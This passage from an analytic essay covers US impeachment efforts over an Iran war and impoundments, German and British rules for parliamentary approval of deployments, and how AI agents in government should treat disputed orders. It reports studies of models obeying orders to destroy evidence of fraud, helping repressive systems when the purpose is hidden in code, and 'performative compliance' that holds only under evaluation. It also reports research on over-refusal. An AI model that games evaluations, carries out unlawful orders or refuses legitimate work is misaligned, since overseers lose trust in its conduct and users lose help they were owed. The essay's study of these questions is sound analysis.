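| June 2025 | Trump | Al Green, Democrat | Taking over Congress's power to declare war, after the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites | House tabled it, 344 to 79 |
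| August 2026 | Vought | Sydney Kamlager-Dove, Democrat | Improper impoundment | No floor vote |
| September 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Thomas Massie, Republican | Fighting without authorization from Congress | House sent it to committee, 211 to 204 |
| December 2026 | Trump | Al Green, Democrat | The Iran war | Pending |

The articles of impeachment against Vought followed the cancellation of hundreds of energy grants, mostly in states that had voted against Trump. *Impeaching Russell Thurlow Vought* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026) argued that he should have taken any disagreement through the legislative process instead of withholding the money. *Democrat calls to impeach Vought over energy grants* (Picon, 2026) gave impeachment "virtually no chance" while Republicans controlled Congress. By then, many of the grants had been reinstated, which undid some of the harm to recipients.

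Restoring a grant undoes part of the damage, but it does not answer the charge that cancelling it was illegal.

The eight Hegseth articles, which also covered Venezuela, Yemen and the protection of civilians, came closest to success. On 10 November, a week after the midterm elections, the House voted on sending them to the Judiciary Committee, so members never voted on the charges themselves. All 203 Democrats who voted sided with Massie. Sledge and Turse reported in *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Attempt* (2026) that eleven Democrats were absent, but Massie thought Republican leaders could have found enough votes to win anyway.

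The first article of Massie's resolution, *Impeaching Peter Brian Hegseth, Secretary of Defense, for high crimes and misdemeanors*, accuses Hegseth of starting the Iran war outside the three cases that section 2(c) of the War Powers Resolution allows. The second relies on section 5(c), under which Congress directed the withdrawal in June. Both sections are weak grounds for impeachment, because section 2(c) mainly states Congress's view of the Constitution and section 5(c) probably cannot bind the President after *Chadha*. A House that impeached Hegseth under section 5(c) would risk repeating the mistake of 1868. The 60-day limit in section 5(b), which Green's December resolution also cites, would support a much stronger charge.

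Hegseth defended each operation as lawful, "ordered by the commander in chief", and reported to Congress. He has to accept the executive's legal advice, but the House does not. His reliance on that advice could still reasonably affect how serious a senator considers his conduct.

In a letter of 3 December, *The Best Way to End the War with Iran*, Green (2026) replied to members who would impeach only Hegseth. He explained that he had taken the Hegseth articles and substituted Trump's name, because Trump gave the order. Many Democrats had refused to support his earlier attempts to impeach Trump, including one in September over killings by immigration officers. If they vote to impeach Hegseth but not Trump over the same war, the reason will be their view of whether impeaching a President is wise, since the legal question is nearly identical.

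### Plans for January 2027

Unfinished articles of impeachment lapse when the new Congress begins, so members will have to reintroduce them. Massie has said he will not bring another resolution against Hegseth, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* (2026), but any Democrat can. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries is a 'Hard Yes' on Impeaching Hegseth*, reported on a conservative legal blog that Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, called himself a "hard yes" on impeaching Hegseth. Before the election Jeffries had ruled nothing in or out, and ABC News' *House Democrats plan vast oversight of Trump administration. Impeachment is an option* (2026) predicted that Democrats would focus on Cabinet members rather than a third impeachment of Trump.

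The new majority could impeach Hegseth or Vought without Republican votes. But convicting either would require votes from many Republican senators, since Democrats will be far short of two-thirds. An impeachment on party lines would be weak evidence that the war or the impoundments were illegal. The investigation beforehand could be more useful, because the House could demand the unpublished legal reasoning behind Trump's letters of 1 May. ABC News reported that Democrats are already preparing for officials to ignore subpoenas.

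## Parliamentary approval of military deployments in Germany and the United Kingdom

Impeachment, like most of Congress's remedies, comes after the President has acted. Germany and the United Kingdom have both tried to have the legislature vote before a deployment, but only the German rule is legally binding. A German government may not send soldiers into armed operations abroad without the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, and the Federal Constitutional Court hears complaints that a government has acted without that consent. A British government may use force on its own authority, and although it has often asked the House of Commons first since 2003, it has done so only by custom.

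### How the German rule arose

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not explicitly require parliamentary approval for military deployments. According to the Bundestag research note *Parlamentsheer unter exekutivem Befehl* (2008), the Federal Constitutional Court still stressed in the 1980s that foreign policy belonged to the executive. It changed course in July 1994, in a case about missions that included NATO surveillance flights over the Adriatic. The court held that every deployment of armed forces needs the Bundestag's approval, normally in advance, a general principle it derived from the constitution's defence provisions and German history since 1918. The judges wanted a "parliamentary army" that the executive could not use as an independent source of power.

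The Bundestag can only consent to a deployment or refuse it. It cannot send troops on its own initiative, and *Parliamentary Consent to the Use of German Armed Forces Abroad* (2019) notes that it may not set the scale or length of an operation.

The court left the procedure to legislators, who took almost eleven years to write the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005. Under the act, the government submits a request that states the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers and the planned duration, and the Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not change it. Small missions normally include scouting parties armed only for self-defence and individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces, according to the act as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (*Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2005). They can go through a simplified procedure, in which the request counts as approved unless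 a parliamentary group or five percent of members ask for a debate within seven days.

The government may act before the Bundestag approves when danger allows no delay, or when public debate would endanger the lives of people it is trying to rescue. It must still inform the Bundestag before and during the operation and request approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the act requires the government to end the operation. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent at any time.

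### The flights over Turkey

In February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Turkey feared an Iraqi attack and asked its NATO allies for consultations. NATO sent AWACS radar aircraft, which carry no weapons but can direct fighters and pass targets to missile batteries. The aircraft flew 105 missions over Turkey by mid-April, and Germans made up about a third of the crews. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and refused to ask for parliamentary approval.

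On 20 March 2003, the day the invasion of Iraq began, the opposition Free Democrats moved that the government should seek the Bundestag's approval. They lost by 274 votes to 303 and went to court two days later. The judges acknowledged that the mission might need approval but declined to interrupt it. Five years later, the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. The judgment came too late to affect the flights, so even a binding rule enforceable in court did not stop this deployment.

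The court found a violation even though the Bundestag's majority had voted against insisting on parliament's rights. In a later case, it explained that constitutional bodies cannot waive the rights the Basic Law gives them. A single parliamentary group can therefore sue on behalf of the whole Bundestag, even against the majority's wishes. In the United States, presidents cite failed resolutions as evidence that Congress accepts a war, but the failed motion of 20 March did not help Schröder in this way.

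The court held that the Bundestag must approve a deployment if there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. This has two parts:

1. There must be tangible evidence, from the purpose of the mission, the political and military situation and the soldiers' powers, that the deployment may lead to the use of force.
2. Involvement must be close at hand, so that in practice it depends only on how events happen to turn out.

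The flights met both conditions by the time NATO adopted broader rules of engagement, which took effect on 20 March and let its forces attack aircraft entering Turkish airspace with clearly hostile intent. From then on, German involvement in combat depended only on whether Iraq attacked. The crews would have supplied the information for any shooting, so it did not matter that nobody fired, that the aircraft were unarmed or that the mission was defensive. A theoretical possibility of combat is not enough to require approval, since that exists almost wherever troops operate. But the court resolves doubtful cases in the Bundestag's favor and does not defer to the government's forecast.

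### The German test and "hostilities"

The State Department's 1975 definition of hostilities is based on an exchange of fire. The German court expressly rejected that kind of reading because the Bundestag would then vote only after the shooting had begun and the soldiers could no longer easily leave. The court's test is closer to the 1973 House report, under which some confrontations without shots counted as hostilities.

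Harold Koh defended the 2011 Libyan campaign by citing four limits on it, which would be weak arguments under the German test. Crews who help to aim weapons need parliamentary approval even if their role in an alliance is a supporting one, though tanker crews might be a harder case. The risk of escalation supports an early vote, because the court assumes that any deployment can grow into a larger war. In 2015 the court also refused to exempt operations of minor military importance. The attackers' safety would not help either, since the court asks whether soldiers will be involved in using force, not whether they are in danger. A German government could not have justified destroying boats in the Caribbean for sixty days, or blockading Iran's ports, without parliamentary approval by arguing that its own forces were in no danger.

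The 2005 act defines a deployment as one in which soldiers "are involved in armed operations" or can expect to be, which is about as vague as "hostilities", so better drafting does not explain the difference. German judges have given the act's words a meaning that binds the government, while in the United States the President's lawyers have mostly decided what "hostilities" means.

### The Libyan evacuation

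On 26 February 2011, as Libya slid into civil war, two German military aircraft landed at the desert town of Nafurah and flew out 132 people, 22 of them German. Twenty armed soldiers protected the evacuation, and nobody fired. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before. He later refused the Greens' demand for a retrospective vote, arguing that the mission was humanitarian.

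The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) rejected that argument, because soldiers with orders to defend the evacuees in a civil war could expect to fight. It still ruled for the government, because the danger had justified acting without a vote and the operation had ended before the Bundestag could decide. The government only had to inform the Bundestag promptly and in detail, normally in writing.

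The court reasoned that judging whether the executive acted legally is a task for the court, not the Bundestag, so a retrospective vote has "no legal value". If the Bundestag refuses consent, the government must bring the soldiers home, but the refusal does not make their departure illegal. Although the Bundestag has far more power than Congress to stop a deployment, it has no more power to declare a past one unlawful.

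In December 2015, the Bundestag approved German participation in the campaign against the Islamic State. The Left Party sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) dismissed the case as inadmissible. A parliamentary group can sue to defend the Bundestag's rights, but not to obtain a general ruling on whether a war is legal.

### The British custom

British ministers send troops abroad under the royal prerogative, powers that the government exercises in the Crown's name without needing a statute. Tony Blair broke with earlier practice in March 2003 by asking the Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq before it began, and he won by 412 votes to 149. In 2011 the government said it would observe a convention that the Commons should have an opportunity to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. This wording, which does not commit the government to holding a vote, went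 into the Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own procedures.

The Commons approved military action in Libya by 557 to 13 on 21 March 2011, two days after the bombing began. On 29 August 2013 David Cameron asked for support for military action against Syria's government over its use of chemical weapons and lost by 285 to 272. No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782, according to Strong in *Does Parliament decide on war*. Cameron accepted the result at once, although no law obliged him to. The motion promised a second vote before any British strike, so passing it would not have given final authorization, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*.

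Cameron obeyed a vote that had no legal force, while Donald Trump ignored the June 2026 resolution, which at least had a basis in statute. This is probably because a prime minister needs the Commons' support to stay in office. A president does not need the confidence of Congress, so he risks much less by ignoring a majority.

The same dependence gives prime ministers a reason not to seek Parliament's approval. Strong was among those who thought in 2013 that a new constitutional convention had emerged, but it weakened within a few years. In April 2018 Theresa May joined strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without a vote before or after, justifying them on humanitarian grounds. On 11 January 2024 Rishi Sunak's government joined American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, calling them limited action in self-defence. The Institute for Government observes that both governments had been considering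 the strikes for days, so the strikes were premeditated. By one test, from the House of Commons Library, Parliament should approve premeditated action in advance.

### Britain and the Iran war

Prime Minister Keir Starmer kept Britain out of the first American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 and at first refused to let the United States use British bases. On 1 March he allowed their use for what he called defensive action against Iranian missiles and drones. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) reported that the permission covered bases such as RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. British pilots were already flying to protect British nationals in the region.

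The Commons did not vote on any of this. According to Parallel Parliament's *Middle East Debate* (2026), Starmer told members on 2 March that the convention calls for a vote only on offensive action and could not extend to defensive action, which has to happen quickly.

That is a good reason not to vote first, but not a reason to avoid a vote afterwards, as the Commons held over Libya in 2011 and as German law would require for German pilots. The urgency also passed. Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, kept the permission in place in July and still classed the American strikes as defensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

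British ministers can avoid a parliamentary vote by calling military action "defensive", much as US presidents avoid seeking congressional approval by reading "hostilities" narrowly. *Prime Minister* (Lewis, 2026) records Julian Lewis, a Conservative member, asking whether an airstrike on a battery in Iran that was firing at British bases would be offensive or defensive. Starmer replied that destroying Iran's ability to make such strikes was legal as collective self-defence. Self-defence may well make a strike lawful under international law, but that does not settle whether Parliament should vote on it. The German court treats a deployment's defensive purpose as irrelevant to the need for parliamentary consent.

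German law would not have covered the bases, though, because it applies to German soldiers abroad and not to an ally's aircraft. A British private member's bill, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, would cover both. It would require Parliament's approval for an ally's use of British bases in an armed conflict, and require ministers to withdraw permission if Parliament refused. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support. William Hague, then foreign secretary, promised in 2011 to put the convention into law, but the government later dropped the plan.

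### What happens if the legislature does nothing

| | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rule applies | The government first, then the Constitutional Court without deference | The government | In practice, the President's lawyers |
| Who can sue | Any parliamentary group | Nobody | Individual members almost never can; whether a whole chamber can is unsettled |
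| If the legislature does nothing | The troops stay at home, unless the simplified procedure or an emergency applies | The government may go ahead | By statute the war must end after sixty days, but in 2026 it went on |

With the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress tried to make its inaction block a military operation, as parliament's inaction does in Germany. But the resolution's deadline starts running only after forces are involved, and no court has enforced it. Ending a war against the President's will therefore takes two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, while a German government needs a parliamentary majority to begin one. German mandates also expire, because each request states a planned duration, and the government needs another vote to continue.

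The German rule may be less strict in practice than it looks, because a chancellor normally leads a majority. The Bundestag seems never to have refused a request outright. The votes can still be politically difficult. In November 2001 Schröder had to combine approval for German troops in the American-led campaign against terrorism with a vote of confidence in himself, and he won with two more votes than he needed.

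### Speed, secrecy and allies

The Nafurah flights are a fair answer to critics who argue that prior consent is slow, since the government approved them one evening and carried them out the next afternoon without breaking the law. But the emergency exception is narrow. The court would not apply it to the flights over Turkey because the danger there had grown over several weeks, leaving time for a vote.

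Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a public vote. The 2005 act protects secret rescues but has no similar exception for a planned raid or a surprise strike, so a German government would have to show that the danger allowed no delay before launching one without prior approval. The British convention avoids the problem by exempting special forces altogether. *Mind the Gap*, a briefing on the convention, warns that this exemption hides more of the fighting from Parliament as governments use special forces more.

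Allies have the strongest complaint, because they cannot be sure that German soldiers will be there when they need them. In a leaked cable from May 2008, published by Scoop as *German Out-of-Area Deployment Update*, the American embassy predicted that the ruling on Turkey would make German deployments "even more cumbersome". A German general told the court that withdrawing the German crews from the AWACS force would have made NATO stop the whole operation. Contrary to what the government wanted, the judges concluded that if withdrawing later does so much damage, it is better for the alliance that the Bundestag decides before the aircraft leave.

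That reply works well for an operation the allies have weeks to plan, but it is less convincing for a permanently mixed unit that may have to react within hours, where a Bundestag vote could ground aircraft that other countries rely on. The simplified procedure eases this problem only for individual soldiers serving in NATO, EU or UN missions, not for a third of an AWACS fleet's crews.

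## What AI developers and governments say about unlawful orders

The German, British and US governments need people to fly their aircraft and release their money, and those people can object. Captain Nathan Smith sued in 2016 because he thought his orders were part of an illegal war. Governments are now giving some of this work to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to carry out tasks. Agents take no oath and do not fear prison, so whether they object to an illegal order depends on how their developers trained them and on the terms of the government's purchase.

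### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would stay loyal to the person or body it works for but would refuse to do anything illegal on their behalf. The paper calls a loyal agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

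O'Keefe and colleagues start from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent must normally obey the principal's instructions, but only if they are lawful, and is personally liable for wrongs committed on orders. These rules assume that the agent has legal duties. An AI system has none, so a principal could use one to do illegal work and the system could not be punished for it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly.

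In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the statute covers only a "person", the medical staff did not know about the forgery, and the state may be immune.

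Something similar could happen with public money. Certifying officers are personally liable for improper payments, but an AI agent approving payments would have no salary to lose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more extreme risk, in which leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them and so no longer need human supporters to seize power.

### When the law is disputed

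O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent will often face unclear law, and they consider two ways for it to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could destabilize the legal system. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties its judgment to a human authority. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a presidential pardon.

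The second method is more attractive but works badly for war powers. O'Keefe and colleagues point to rules that bind the executive yet are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form". An agent that asked how a court would rule on the blockade of Iran after the sixtieth day would probably predict a dismissal and be right, but it would learn nothing about whether the blockade was legal. It would have more precedent to draw on in spending disputes, since judges decided *Train* and *New Haven* on the merits.

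They also ask whether Congress could require the executive to use such agents, but leave the question open. The President, usually through OLC, can settle what the law means for the executive branch, and a law-following agent might reject an interpretation that binds every official around it. They worry that a single trial judge could change the behavior of every agent at once, and suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such cases first. Their ten research questions do not cover how much weight an agent should give to a legislature's finding that the executive is breaking the law.

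### Criticisms and later work

The main technical objection is that nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, citing Spanish and British law, which already let some entities without legal personality bear obligations. But she warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while under evaluation and stops once oversight weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods do not guarantee compliance. The objection applies equally to any other standard of good behavior, so it is more a reason to monitor agents after deployment than to prefer a different standard.

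Her second criticism is more relevant to disputes between branches of government. An agent trained to follow the letter of the law may look for the nearest action that technically satisfies the wording. To follow the spirit of the law, an agent needs the moral and social judgment that legal rules were supposed to replace. Trump's letters of 1 May, which declared the hostilities over during a blockade, show what following only the letter can look like.

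More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that few participants disputed that the threat of legal liability would restrain AI government agents less than human ones. Participants were more doubtful that agents should automatically obey every rule, because legislators often write laws without expecting perfect enforcement. They also asked whether an agent should interpret statutes by their text or by their purpose. That choice could decide how an agent interprets "hostilities", since one that looked to purpose would give the 1973 House report much more weight.

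A wider field called legal alignment studies these questions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three approaches, which use legal rules as the content of an AI system's values, legal methods to guide its reasoning, and legal concepts as models for solving alignment problems. The second approach is the most useful for contested law, because it would train a system in how lawyers handle ambiguity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the legal theorists Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein, who disagreed about what a judge should do when explicit law does not settle a case. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that AI agents will also help write, interpret and enforce the law they are supposed to follow.

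*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each action an AI agent takes, as it takes it, against the legislation, regulations and court decisions then in force. These would include the 1983 Lebanon law, but not a GAO decision or the June resolution on Iran.

### What developers tell their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining or using power through a fair process or by evading legal and constitutional limits, whether that power remains subject to real checks, and whether they are acting openly. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models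 not to take illegal actions and ruled out using them for persecution or mass surveillance.

Neither document appears to name a final judge of what is lawful, so the model has to determine that itself. Anthropic's questions allow a legislature's finding to count as evidence that a President is escaping a check on his power. But a President who reports to Congress, publishes his reasons and faces elections could give plausible answers to all three questions.

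These rules may also not apply to the agents that matter most here. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic wrote its constitution for "our mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledged that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* found that, in workplace scenarios that broke European Union law, models mostly did not refuse actions their developers prohibited, though results varied widely.

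### Who decides what "lawful" means

The US government's main directive on military and intelligence AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It requires AI systems to operate "in accordance with applicable laws, government policies, and guidance", forbids their use for unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. It defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It does not mention Congress or specify who decides whether an objective is lawful. In practice the executive's own lawyers decide. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

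Other provisions could make a law-following agent harder to sell. The memorandum requires that no company be able to block the use of a system the military depends on, or disable or degrade it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers. These rules might allow a refusal that the government knew about when it bought the system. But the memorandum also calls for "steerable" systems, whose internal behavior users can shape toward given objectives, and that could include training a refusal away.

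In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, asks whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. He thinks Congress should write them into law. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability sensible but doubts that this administration feels bound by the rules Congress sets.

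The same question lay behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the government gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept "all lawful use" or face penalties, including designation as a supply-chain risk. The Decoder reported that Anthropic refused, arguing that existing laws contain loopholes. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In September the Defense Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

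The deadline fell the day before Trump began the war with Iran, but neither of Anthropic's limits concerned whether Congress had authorized a war. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it could still have used Claude to plan strikes after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit had passed.

OpenAI took the contract. The clause it published, which drew337494's *Perfectly Transparent* reproduces, lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can change that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* makes this criticism of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the word. Three months later,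 NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update that directive.

A company could argue that "all lawful purposes" excludes a war that Congress has not authorized, and that it may withdraw its model. If it were sued or lost payment, it would have the concrete injury that members of Congress lack, though a judge might still consider the dispute a political question. Procurement law also allows a company to negotiate a clearer limit. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that restrictions on government use depend on the type of purchase and what the parties agree. But the government has more bargaining power than most sellers, and it is drafting rules that would require vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*.

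*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records released after a lawsuit. There is a good reason to want this, since a model that won't answer a routine question about the law of neutrality is useless to a military lawyer. But a refusal rate counts justified refusals along with needless ones.

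### Experiments on refusal

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five AI models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, such as surveillance of dissidents and disinformation. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from a blunt request to a routine edit of software whose code clearly showed its repressive purpose. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the grades against human graders.

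Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half of them, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. When Hall embedded the purpose of a request in code, all five models complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose.

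Developers have since released newer models, but the result about code matters for spending disputes because illegal withholding can look like clerical work. If an agent were told to change a date in one of the footnotes that held up the Ukraine money, the task would look like a small edit, with no reference to impoundment.

A model can also refuse a request and then help with it. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 44.4 percent of 18 requests for disinformation and censorship, the lowest rate of any category in the test. When asked for a government tool to suppress protest, it declined to give instructions but then described how such a system would combine facial recognition, phone records and social media to identify organizers.

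*I must delete the evidence* (2026) gave each AI model ten chances to obey a company chief executive's orders to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 always obeyed, Grok 4 obeyed half the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 never did. Because the crimes were obvious, the test shows whether a model will refuse when the law is clear.

Models can also be too deferential to rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4 percent of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In most cases the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this did not reliably change what they did. A model like that might recognize that an order's legality was in doubt and still follow whichever instruction looked most official.

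The military benchmarks mostly concern the law of armed conflict, which governs how soldiers fight. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 scenarios and found that they refused inconsistently. Commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused comparable ones set in the former Soviet Union. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) counts any refusal of a question that fits military doctrine as a failure. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing openly illegal targeting orders is not enough to show that a model is legally safe, because real conflicts include many unclear cases.

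No published experiment appears to test how AI models respond when the executive's lawyers call an order lawful and a legislature calls it illegal. A strike can satisfy every rule in the military benchmarks and still be part of a war that Congress has voted to end. Researchers could test this simply with the Ukraine case by asking a model to extend the hold on the money, first without GAO's decision in its files and then with it.

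## Should an AI agent heed a legislature's finding of illegality

Neither published experiments nor developers' rules settle what an AI agent should do when the executive's lawyers and a legislature disagree about whether an order is lawful. A rule for this situation has to address separately how likely the act is to be illegal and what the agent should do at that likelihood. An agent could be right to carry out an order it considers probably illegal, for example if refusing would leave soldiers without air defence. It could also be right to pause when it is very unsure whether an act is illegal, if the act would do permanent harm and the pause would last an hour.

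The agent could follow the executive's lawyers, treat the legislature's finding as binding, wait for a court, or weigh each finding as evidence according to its form and source.

### Following the executive's lawyers

The argument for following the executive's lawyers has three premises:

1. The President can settle what the law means for the executive branch, usually through OLC.
2. Human officials must follow that reading, even if they find GAO's more convincing.
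3. An AI agent that does an official's job should not have more freedom to interpret the law than the official had.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with human officials. Voters can replace a President who gets the law wrong, but they did not elect the company that trained the agent. If agents could overrule the Justice Department, a few engineers would in effect decide what the law is for a whole department.

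*The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, published by Executive Functions, describes a personal reason officials also have to follow OLC. Officers must obey orders, but not patently illegal ones. An OLC opinion approving an operation resolves this dilemma because it protects anyone who relies on it from later punishment. That is fair to a person with no better source of advice. But an AI agent cannot go to prison and does not need this protection, so its remaining reasons to follow the opinion are the opinion's authority and the quality of its reasoning.

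The main objection is that the President chooses these lawyers and can dismiss them. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* described the firing of three judge advocates general, the armed forces' senior lawyers, as the latest step in an effort to weaken legal obstacles to Trump's will. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, recalls that Hegseth claimed such officers would be "roadblocks". *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* describes a scheme to station autonomous drones in every country, with orders to attack that country's leader if the system determined that this would serve American interests. It says the government would have a "colorable argument" that the scheme was legal, meaning one that prominent scholars or the President's own lawyers have advanced. An agent that accepted any argument of this quality would refuse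 very little.

AI agents that always obeyed the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) would give its opinions more practical power than they have ever had over human staff. When thousands of people carried out the President's orders, some of them objected, resigned or delayed. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces these people, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or slow it down. Defenders of deferring to OLC can reply that officials have always had to accept the opinions of lawyers the President picked, and that elections are the remedy, but this was easier to accept when some of the staff resisted.

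### Treating the legislature's finding as binding

The opposite rule is to defer to Congress, because the Constitution gives it the powers over war and money. When the branches disagree about a limit on the President, the President's lawyers are judging their own client's case. Congress wrote the limit, so its reading should prevail. On war, supporters can also cite the text of section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution. Representative Gregory Meeks, who introduced the June resolution on Iran, said in a statement reported by CBS News that it "is binding under the War Powers Resolution" whatever Trump says.

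Under *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, neither a concurrent resolution nor a GAO decision can bind the executive. If every AI agent in government stopped work when a chamber voted, that would in effect restore the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down. Supporters of such a design can answer that *Chadha* limits how Congress may change people's legal duties and does not stop a developer from building a cautious product. That is true, but a private company would then be deciding what effect a vote in Congress has, and the President could buy a different product.

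Congress could instead pass a law that attaches conditions to the money the government needs to buy and run AI agents, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Under their proposal, the government would have to prove, by a specified test, that its agents follow the law before it deployed them. A condition that made agents stop whenever a chamber voted would probably fail under *Chadha*. It would be legally safer to require agents to get a written justification from a named official before continuing after a GAO finding. That would resemble the freeze on protested contracts, which courts upheld partly because the executive could override it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers to the objection that such laws intrude on the President's power to interpret the law, but they want the argument to be "airtight" because the present Supreme Court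 is sympathetic to presidential power.

### Waiting for a court

Judges do not work for either side, and most lawyers accept that their rulings settle what the law means. An agent that waited for a court would not have to rely on a President who favors his own policies or on opponents who want to defeat them, and it would not need the legal skill to decide the question itself.

An agent that waits for a court to rule still has to do something in the meantime, and usually this means carrying out the disputed order. Some disputes never reach a court. After the June vote on Iran, Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* reported that it was unclear who might have standing to sue. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that agents can also act at a speed and scale that may leave judges no time to intervene, so people can only seek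 a remedy after the damage is done.

A better version of this rule would have the agent obey any court order and avoid completing an irreversible step while a judge still has time to rule. Judge Jia Cobb similarly suspended the deadline for housing money hours before it lapsed. This version works for budget disputes, where someone usually has standing to sue, but it gives no guidance about a war that no court will consider.

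### Weighing findings as evidence

An agent can also treat a finding as evidence about the law without obeying the body that issued it. A finding is evidence of illegality if the body is more likely to issue it when an act is illegal than when it is legal. How much more likely depends on the finding's form and source, which is why a reasoned GAO decision is stronger evidence than most votes.

Suppose an agent thinks an act is equally likely to be legal or illegal, and an audit office issues findings of illegality against 80 percent of illegal acts and 15 percent of legal ones. In 200 disputes, half of them over illegal acts, the office would issue 80 correct findings and 15 mistaken ones, so a finding raises the probability of illegality from 50 to 84 percent (80 of 95). If a chamber passes nearly party-line resolutions against 55 percent of illegal acts and 45 percent of legal ones, a resolution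 raises the probability only to 55 percent. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Source (illustrative figures) | Finding issued if the act is illegal | Finding issued if it is legal | Probability of illegality after a finding | Probability if the body considers the act and makes no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
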